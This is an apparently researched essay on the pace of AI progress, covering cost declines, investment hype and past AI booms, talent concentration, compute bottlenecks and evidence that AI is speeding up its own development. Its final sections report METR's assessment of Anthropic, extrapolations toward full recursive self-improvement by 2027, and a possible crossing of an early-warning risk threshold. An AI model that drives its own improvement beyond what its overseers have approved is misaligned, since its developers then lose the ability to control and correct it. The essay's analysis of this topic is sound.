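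Existing abilities would also keep getting cheaper. Epoch AI found that the price of output at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card reach the level of the leading systems within a year. In September 2026 it estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. So far, total spending has risen as costs have fallen, because use has grown even faster, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes.

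A crash would probably delay abilities that no system has yet reached, unless AI had already taken over enough of the research to make up for the missing chips. Some of the fall in prices comes from developers using their largest models to train smaller ones, and those savings would run out if the largest models stopped improving. Work by Gundlach and colleagues also suggests that better methods alone would bring slower progress at a fixed scale. People would probably still get today's AI at a small fraction of its present price.

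## Whether public attention speeds progress or gets in its way

Investors have to hear of an idea before they can fund it. In 2010 very few rich people took human-level AI seriously, but a conference about the singularity helped DeepMind's founders find one who did.

### From the Singularity Summit to OpenAI

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He told TIME that after reading it he estimated a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028. He believed his forecast enough to return to university in 2003 for a doctorate in AI. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

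The new company needed an investor. Peter Thiel, a cofounder of PayPal, had started the Singularity Summit with Kurzweil and Yudkowsky in 2006 and helped pay for it. Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit. Hassabis's talk, listed in DeepMind's *Demis Hassabis*, was about using neuroscience to build AGI.

According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Hassabis met Thiel at the conference and won his backing there. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) describes a party at Thiel's house, where Hassabis talked about the bishop and the knight, chess pieces of equal value but very different strengths. He had prepared for the meeting for a year. The accounts are compatible, because Thiel gave the party for the Summit's speakers, according to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* (2021). Thiel later invested about $2.25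 million, DeepMind's first significant funding.

Shared belief explains only part of this. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, reports that Thiel liked the company partly because so few others believed in it. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Mallaby also writes that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". Hassabis seems to have used the Summit mainly to reach Thiel.

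Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind, and his boasting about it to Google's cofounder Larry Page may have prompted Google to buy the company in 2014 for more than $500 million. Musk had tried to buy it himself. In 2015 he helped found OpenAI. He said it was meant to be "a counterweight to Google", in a post quoted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman frets over ‘potentially scary’ A.I. tools* (Mollman, 2023). The founders announced pledges of $1 billion, but OpenAI later said that the nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

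Yudkowsky had spent years warning that machines smarter than people could destroy humanity. In a February 2023 post reproduced in Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Altman said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funded and been "critical in the decision to start openai". If he was right, warnings about the technology attracted money and competitors much as promises did.

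Altman probably gives him too much credit. In 2012, Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students at the University of Toronto produced the image recognition result that persuaded most technology companies to take neural networks seriously. Researchers at Google later invented the transformer. Neither group needed the Summit to do this work. Belief in the singularity probably had more effect on which companies led the field and how early they started than on whether the technology would work.

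### What ChatGPT brought in

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI no longer depended on a few believers. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2024 reports that private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, rose almost eightfold in 2023 to $25.2 billion. Total private investment in AI fell slightly that year, so at first the attention mostly moved money within the field, and the much larger sums came later.

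Researchers moved into the field as well. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received roughly 9,000 to 10,500 papers a year from 2020 to 2022, and 21,575 in 2025. This increase overstates the growth in research, because language models also made papers easier to write.

ChatGPT also made companies less cautious. According to *Book review*, OpenAI rushed its release because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release something similar. Mallaby concludes that the incentives to move gradually "crumbled" once consumers embraced ChatGPT. Five months later, Hassabis told him it was "wartime."

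It is hard to say how much attention itself contributed to this. ChatGPT was useful as well as famous, and investors might have responded to a useful product that was less famous. Earlier periods are a better test, because AI had plenty of publicity then and much less to sell.

### Forecasts that help to fulfill themselves

In *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), the sociologists Brown and Michael argue that expectations matter most before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet demonstrate its value but investment has to continue. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) summarizes *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) on how a promise attracts investment, talent and legitimacy, which then make it more likely to come true. Legg is an unusually clear example because he forecast human-level AI and then started a company to build it.

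The standard example is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later cofounded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for a decade. In 1975 he changed this to every two years. Mollick (2006) describes how companies used the law to set production goals, and how meeting those goals then seemed to confirm the law.

Moore intended his law to work this way, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at Fairchild and Intel. Intel relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment, so it could not keep shrinking transistors on its own. Moore and his closest associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and helped establish national and international roadmaps.

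Suppose a new generation of chips needs five suppliers, and each has an independent 80% chance of being ready on time. The chance that all five will be ready is only 33%. If a roadmap with a shared date raises each supplier's chance to 95%, the chance that all five will be ready rises to 77%, even though no supplier has made a new discovery.

But expectations do not guarantee progress. Moore had to slow his own forecast in 1975, and each later doubling still needed about 15% more research effort than the last. Moore's law gave companies a reason to pay for that extra effort. Some confident expectations fail. Airlines took out options on more than 70 Concordes, but only 14 entered commercial service.

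Scaling laws may now play a similar part in AI, because they help developers decide how much capacity to order years before they can use it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models and checked by people, treats investment as a useful signal of when AGI will arrive, because investors have their own money at stake. But forecasts also attract funding and talent. If investors rely on forecasts and forecasters rely on investment, the two are not independent evidence.

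Critics think many promises about AI never deserved this much influence. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) calls them "sociotechnical fictions" that pass for factual knowledge. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (2024) defines hype as claims without empirical or rigorous theoretical support, and holds researchers largely responsible for it. A claim can be hype by that definition and still turn out to be true, as some of the bolder claims about AI and mathematics have. But investors who act on such claims are taking a much bigger risk than they may realize.

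### The booms that ended

AI has disappointed its backers before. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a survey of AI by the mathematician James Lighthill, who found that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. He blamed much of this on the "combinatorial explosion", which made methods that worked on small puzzles fail on real problems. A program that must choose among ten options at each of ten steps faces 10 billion possible sequences, and with twenty steps it faces 10 billion times as many.

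The council then withdrew support from most British AI research. In the United States, the Defense Department's research agency, DARPA, spent about $15 million on a five-year speech-understanding program that began in 1971 and then declined to fund a successor.

Money returned in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply many handwritten rules. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. In 1982 Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical reasoning. Although the project was still only a plan, rival governments reacted much as Goertzel later imagined they would to a demonstration of AGI. Britain started the £350 million Alvey program in 1983, and the United States spent about $1 billion on its Strategic Computing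 Initiative over the following decade.

This boom also ended. In 1987 the market for computers specialized for AI programs, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed as cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Expert systems were expensive to maintain because each new rule could conflict with the old ones. Japan ended its project in 1992, after spending more than $400 million without producing a commercial success.

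In the 1980s, most of the attention and money went to AI based on rules and logic, an approach that failed. Neural networks, which have since been far more successful, got much less. Hinton and a few others kept working on them, with modest Canadian funding from 2004. More attention in the 1970s might not have helped neural networks much, because nothing in 1973 was nearly as powerful as the two video-game graphics cards Hinton's group used to train its 2012 system.

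The current boom has a much stronger commercial basis, with annualized revenue of about $100 billion. But expert systems also had paying customers, and their market still collapsed once the costs exceeded the benefits. The fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 has not become a similar collapse, since the leading companies can still raise money.

### Attention in a crowded field

A field can also produce so many papers that its members struggle to notice the best ones. In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. They expected new ideas to do worse in fields that publish more papers each year, because overloaded readers judge new work by how it relates to papers they already know, and because new ideas that arrive close together compete for the same readers before any can spread.

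The citations fit this prediction. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%. The list of leading papers also became more stable as fields grew.

Chu and Evans then measured disruption by comparing the number of later papers that cite a new paper but not the work it built on with the number that cite both. The last column of the table shows their estimates multiplied by the number of papers.

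| Papers a year in the field | Share that disrupt earlier work | Share among the most disruptive 5% of papers | Number in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

In larger fields, a much smaller share of papers is highly disruptive, but the number of such papers is still higher. A field with 100 times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, so doubling the papers adds about a third more highly disruptive ones. If papers measured research effort and highly disruptive papers measured progress, the exponent m in the research growth equation would be about 0.4, far below the 1.40 that Chan and colleagues obtained for AI. Both assumptions may be wrong, but the table suggests that progress continues as a field gets more crowded, with severely diminishing returns.

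Chu and Evans cannot rule out other causes. Fields tend to grow as they age, and an old field may have settled on its main ideas. In their supplement, they still find an effect of size after allowing for time. Experienced researchers also cited the famous papers more often as their fields grew, which supports the idea that crowding changes how people read.

AI may be partly exempt from this slowdown. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about the study, finds the study's argument plausible but names deep learning as an exception, because small laboratories can test a new method themselves and have good reason to adopt it if it works. This is much of the reason the transformer spread through a large field within a few years. A new theory of why deep learning works would be harder to check and more likely to be overlooked.

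By 2026 AI tools had made the crowding worse. On 1 October arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education. Few researchers write more than 24 papers a year, so the cap can restrict only the most prolific.

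STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set stricter rules for its 2027 meeting. Each author may submit at most five papers, the submissions are public, and an author must explain each one on video. The organizers said AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Even with these rules, the conference had 1,665 submissions on its public list in November, compared with about 800 for each of the previous two meetings.

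These papers do not represent a matching increase in research effort, but people still have to sort through them. AI may eventually help with that too. Mathematicians can trust a proof written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, without reading all of it. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) the day after its release. Mathematicians still need to decide which results are worth understanding.

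### Chollet's claim about language models

In June 2024, François Chollet, who created the ARC tests of abstract reasoning, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by perhaps five to ten years. In his view, its success had caused the leading laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", leaving little money or talent for other approaches.

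Later results on his own tests are evidence against a delay that large. OpenAI's o3 model scored 3% on the second version of the tests in May 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026. When the third version appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. By November, Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize, the organization that runs the tests.

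Chollet can reply that these systems are no longer the language models he criticized. Developers have trained them to work through problems at length before answering, and when o3 did well on the first version of his test in December 2024, he called the result a genuine breakthrough. But the companies that added this ability had grown rich from language models, so the attention seems to have brought in money for at least some of the research he thought it was crowding out. It has also helped critics of language models raise money. Yann LeCun left Meta to build a different kind of AI, and investors gave his company about $1 billion.

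Nobody can know whether another approach would have worked sooner with the same resources. Chollet's complaint about secrecy has better support. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design and training method, so outsiders could not build on them.

### Attention as a source of opposition

Some people who hear about AI do not want more of it. In a July 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 62% of Americans were concerned about AI and 21% were excited. The institute is not a neutral pollster, because its director wants AI development halted. Sarma and colleagues list organized opposition among the things that could slow AI's effect on society, however capable the technology is.

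Appeals to the companies have achieved little so far. In March 2023 an open letter that eventually gathered more than 30,000 signatures asked laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. None of the leading developers did, and Musk, who signed the letter, incorporated xAI that same month.

The 2026 calls to control the pace of AI came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported him. By then Axios had reported that leading AI executives believed the singularity was arriving, so some of the people who made the boldest promises were also asking for a slowdown.

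Amodei opposes a general pause. In November he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block dangerous training runs, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If each model takes six months to develop, that wait would make each generation take between a third and a half longer. If automated research cut development to one month, the wait would make up at least two-thirds of the cycle. The wait would therefore slow progress most in an intelligence explosion. As long as everyone obeyed the rule, it would also prevent progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, because the time between generations could no longer shrink toward zero.

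David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, because a slowdown could help the leading companies. But it does not explain why more than a thousand employees asked for something similar, though many of them own shares in those companies.

Local opposition to data centers has had more direct effects. Between May 2024 and March 2025, opponents helped block $18 billion of American projects and delay another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks these disputes. It counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in the next three months. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use and noise, and these objections rarely depend on their views about superintelligence.

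These figures overstate the loss of computing power, because they include the full announced value of each project and developers can often build elsewhere. Capital spending kept rising after 2025 despite the disputes. But opposition can spread from counties to national politics. Reuters reported in November 2026 that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Electricity and building sites already take years to secure, so such delays could set AI companies back more than any open letter has.

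## Whether gathering talent in a few places speeds discovery

Money and attention speed up AI partly by bringing in people. The argument from talent is that more researchers make more discoveries, and that the best of them discover more when they work together in a few well-funded companies. The first claim could be true even if it made no difference where people worked. For discovery to speed up, any gain has to more than offset falling research productivity.

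### How many researchers there are, and where they work

The national counts in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* add up to about 523,000 AI authors and inventors in 21 countries in 2025. The United States has 220,520 of them, India 50,460 and Germany 48,520. The data leave out China, which publishes more AI research than any other country. More of these people still move to the United States than leave it, but the number moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017 and by 80% in the last year.

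The companies that train the leading models employ only a small share of the total. Anthropic's staff grew from roughly 940 to 5,300 in the 21 months to the end of September 2026, about 2.7-fold a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI planned to nearly double its staff to 8,000 in 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to nearly double headcount this year* (2026).

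Headcount is only a rough guide to research effort, as Todd noted. Epoch AI found that job openings had grown most in technical roles that help clients deploy AI. Headcount also leaves out work done by AI. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that, since April 2026, the company's monthly internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, has exceeded its staff costs, excluding share awards.

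Companies have hired many of their best researchers from universities. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) tracked 60,701 AI researchers and found that about 8% had moved from universities to companies. Those who moved had published more than those who stayed, and their papers were cited more often. Their citations rose at first after the move, but the gain shrank the longer they worked in industry. That could mean they discovered less, or only that their employers let them publish less.

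In the United States and Canada, universities hired 79 new AI PhDs in 2022 and 145 in 2024, while industry hiring barely rose, from 280 to 288. Stanford HAI says this challenges the story of a "brain drain" from universities to industry. But the figures exclude established researchers and end in 2024. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since recruited Jelani Nelson, who led computer science at Berkeley, and the economist Charles Jones, whose growth model underlies much of the work on intelligence explosions. Jones joined while on leave from Stanford.

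### What the pay offers show

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered leading researchers and executives packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and in rare cases $1 billion. More than 20 people left OpenAI for Meta, according to Al Bayan's *«ثمن الريادة».. 1.5 مليون دولار لكل موظف في «أوبن أيه آي»*. OpenAI's share awards averaged $1.5 million per employee that year. Wilkins's *Your Jaw Will Hit the Floor When You Find Out How Much* puts the company's staff at about 4,000, which would bring the total to about $6 billion, nearly half of OpenAI's revenue.

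The largest reported offer went to Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab. It could have been worth $1.5 billion if Meta's shares did well, but he turned it down. He joined Meta a few months later on undisclosed terms and announced his departure in September 2026, according to 金融界's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026).

Pay kept rising in 2026. In mid-2026 Anthropic had yet to expense $23.7 billion of share awards, more than $4 million for each person it employed in September. In China, an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year (a little under $300,000), twice as much as in 2025, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*.

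High pay shows that companies think these researchers are valuable to them, not that hiring them speeds up the whole field. 宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that companies bid according to what they would lose if a rival hired the person instead. Such a bidding war can move researchers around at enormous cost without increasing their number. In one year, Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785.

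Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% on the same count, and its median researcher had been there for 0.8 years. The growth explains the short tenure without high turnover. If a group grows by 150% in a year, at least 60% of its members must have arrived within that year, even if nobody has left.

### What researchers gain by working together

Much of what a laboratory's researchers know about training models never appears in a paper. This "recipe", as researchers call it, includes the mix of data, the order of the training stages and the many things that failed. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead the main stage of training for a large model. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led such work on images and video at Alibaba, and soon made the advances behind its video generator, Seedance. Such stories are plausible, but headhunters have an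 interest in telling them, and nobody knows how ByteDance would have done without Zhou.

The evidence that researchers benefit from having others nearby is better, though it comes from outside AI. The economist Enrico Moretti studied American patents from 1971 to 2007 and compared the same inventors before and after they moved. An inventor whose local cluster was twice as large produced about 5% more patents a year. Moretti also looked at Rochester, New York, where Kodak's decline roughly halved the local high-tech cluster. Inventors there who had never worked for Kodak or in photography became about a fifth less productive than inventors elsewhere.

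The benefit may depend on the kind of work. The economist Fabian Waldinger found no sign that scientists in German departments became less productive after the Nazi government dismissed many of their best colleagues. Even if Moretti's figure holds for AI, a 5% gain from doubling a cluster is far too small to cause a runaway by itself.

Access to compute is probably a stronger reason to join a large company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is more than 400 chips for each employee it had in 2025, although many of the chips served customers. Few universities could give a researcher nearly as much. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted in 2025, and universities produced one on their own.

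Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, found a similar advantage in 25 years of papers. All-industry teams were several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. The result held after controlling for seniority, prestige and team size, so companies' hiring of famous people does not fully explain it, and compute is the obvious remaining explanation.

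### What secrecy and duplication cost

The same companies now share much less of what they learn. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code and made the code fully open for only four. This reduces the benefit of gathering talent, because other laboratories can use a discovery only after it leaks or they reproduce it.

Rediscovery wastes effort, since each idea can raise the quality of AI only once. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correctly balancing a model's size against the amount of data. If three rivals each spend a year finding the same trick, the field has spent three years of work on one improvement. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes". It is hard to measure in AI because companies do not publish what they have tried.

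Companies cannot keep secrets for long when people change jobs so often. Some applicants describe their team's methods during interviews with a rival, according to 智能涌现. California refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, so methods can spread quickly among the companies around San Francisco. Gathering researchers in one region may therefore help the field more than gathering them in one company, which can more easily keep their knowledge to itself.

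Talent can also move out of the largest companies. In August 2026 Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left with three other senior researchers to start a new company. Their departure may slow Google down, but they also take what they know to another laboratory.

### What universities lose

University teams publish most AI research, and Liang and colleagues found that this work was more novel than industry's. Papers written jointly by university and industry researchers had the most impact but were less novel than purely academic work. If companies hire away the people who try unusual ideas and have them improve the current kind of model, progress could speed up for some years and then slow for lack of alternatives. Nobody has shown that this is happening, and novel papers are not necessarily useful.

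The evidence of harm to teaching is stronger. The economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin studied AI professors who left North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors specialized in deep learning, the technique behind today's models. Gofman and Jin think the most likely explanation is that the founders had learned less about AI. Companies that hire professors therefore get help now but somewhat reduce the later supply of skilled people. A company that expects to automate research within a few years may not care, because the reduction takes longer than that to appear.

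### When experiments compete for the same chips

Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers and enough chips for 200 experiments a week. If it hires 100 more researchers without buying more chips, each researcher can run one experiment a week instead of two. The new researchers still help if they choose better experiments or learn more from small ones, but they are unlikely to double the laboratory's output.

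How much extra researchers help depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labor can replace compute. At zero, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. Between zero and 1, they help, but a fixed stock of chips limits how much they can add. At 1 or above, there is no such limit. The table assumes that labor and compute matter equally at the start and shows how total research effort changes when only the number of researchers grows.

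| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with twice the researchers | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 |
| 0.89 | 1.40 | 16 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 |

The exact elasticity hardly matters for ordinary hiring unless it is close to zero, but it matters a great deal for a company that could run thousands of artificial researchers on its chips.

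Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute in AI research. They used wages, staff numbers, chip prices and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how the laboratories responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers. In the baseline version, research compute per employee rose by about 2.6% for every 1% fall in the relative price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58, so labor and compute replace each other easily.

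Their other version counts experiments near the size of the leading models instead of raw compute, and the estimate falls to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

The versions disagree because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Chips got cheaper, but leading models grew so quickly that testing an idea at full size became more expensive relative to wages. Meanwhile, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the price of a calculation is the right measure, compute was probably replacing labor, but if the price of a large experiment is the right one, laboratories probably could not do without compute.

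One reason to prefer the version with large experiments is that taking account of the size of training runs completely changed the baseline's result, which should not have happened if the baseline were right. However, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction does not matter, but if it changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong. The assumption also fixes the number of large experiments each laboratory could run, which is one of the main inputs to the estimate.

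The baseline estimate is also uncertain. It rests on 27 yearly observations, and calculating the price of compute differently lowers the elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu call the results of such checks qualitatively similar, but this one puts the elasticity below 1. In their model, software alone could then cause an explosion only if ideas became *easier* to find as AI improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

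Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe the findings as inconclusive. The ideal test would give research teams random amounts of labor and compute, but it would be expensive. As a cheaper test, they suggest asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek, a small laboratory far from San Francisco, is evidence against the idea that talent has to gather in a few rich companies to make progress. It was founded in the Chinese city of Hangzhou in 2023 and had about 200 researchers when it released its R1 model in January 2025, while OpenAI had about 3,000 employees. R1 could reason through problems at length, as OpenAI's o1 had done four months earlier. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, so DeepSeek had to find its own, which it published. According to Stanford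 HAI, R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025.

Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution examined the careers of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. DeepSeek had therefore not simply brought people home from American laboratories.

This is good evidence against the claim that only the largest teams in the main centers can compete. It is weaker evidence against the benefits of clustering, because DeepSeek is a small group of very able people working closely together, backed by a rich hedge fund. DeepSeek also had the advantage of coming later, since finding a second route to a known result is usually easier than finding the first. Google had already published the transformer, Meta had released capable open models, and OpenAI had shown that a model could learn to reason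 at length.

Compute mattered to DeepSeek too, although its talented team did a great deal with limited hardware. It trained the model underlying R1 on 2,048 Nvidia chips at a reported cost of $5.6 million, but that figure covers only the final run, not the experiments before it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that American restrictions on advanced chips worried him more than money did.

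The gap between American and Chinese models remains small. In March 2026 the top American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in the performance rankings that Stanford HAI uses. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Beijing company Z.ai, about six or seven months behind the closed leaders in cybersecurity skills. DeepSeek is therefore no longer the only Chinese laboratory close to the leaders. But China's six leading AI firms together earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which will make it harder for them to keep up if each new round of training costs several times as much as the last.

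## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

If AI already does a useful part of a laboratory's work, its research effort can grow faster than its payroll. Outsiders have found it hard to check whether this is happening because most of the evidence is inside the companies. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic let METR, the nonprofit evaluator that developed the time-horizon measure, examine much of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason.

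### What METR found at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training compute, staffing, the use of AI and the test scores of unreleased models. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

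The main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each test-taker together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method. To detect acceleration, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores, one before and one after a chosen date, and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

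METR estimated this ratio at 1.9 for the period since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic made about two years of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. This is a large change because ten times the training compute adds only about 15 points to the public index. A company whose models went from gaining 15 points a year to gaining 30 would be progressing as if its compute had started growing 100-fold a year instead of tenfold.

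METR's overall judgment was less precise than its statistics. It thought the pace had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true ratio were closer to 1.3 or 3. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace exactly doubled, that would mean other causes alone raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI multiplied that by about 1.7. METR thought those other causes had mattered more in late 2025. Todd similarly argued in 2026 that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the sudden improvement with Claude Mythos Preview.

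METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also saw no sign that a shortage of new methods, data, training compute or compute for experiments would block further progress in the next 12 months. The second finding is directly relevant to the dispute over whether experiments limit automated research, but it is much less certain. METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

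AI was mostly helping people rather than replacing them. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Progress therefore seems to have sped up well before the full automation that the research growth equation describes.

### How far to trust the estimate

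Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster.

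Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated in public, although the report came out shortly before it sold shares to investors, who had reason to welcome news of faster progress. In August the company said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version of that document was just below 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

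A more serious weakness is that the index covers tasks that a computer can grade. AP reported METR's concern that the acceleration might not extend beyond such "well-specified" tasks to messier ones. Much of AI research is messy, including choosing which experiments to run. AI could therefore have become much better at passing tests without improving as much at research.

The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores suggested, so some of the gain credited to the past year came earlier. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to public tests less than its rivals do, which would distort the comparison between companies. METR did not settle on either explanation.

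Part of the evidence comes from models that outsiders could not test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. These models make it harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, and they raise the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue for a single jump.

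Even with these models, a fit with two straight lines can describe only one change of pace. The result would look much the same whether the pace doubled once and then held steady or was starting the continuing acceleration that an intelligence explosion requires. METR reported some evidence that certain growth rates had risen again recently, and gave this as one reason its estimate might be too low.

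Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Both forecasts assume the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. The evidence for that assumption is weak, but METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration before it saw the data, so its result deserves more weight than one from people who were already convinced.

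### Google DeepMind's steadier record

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

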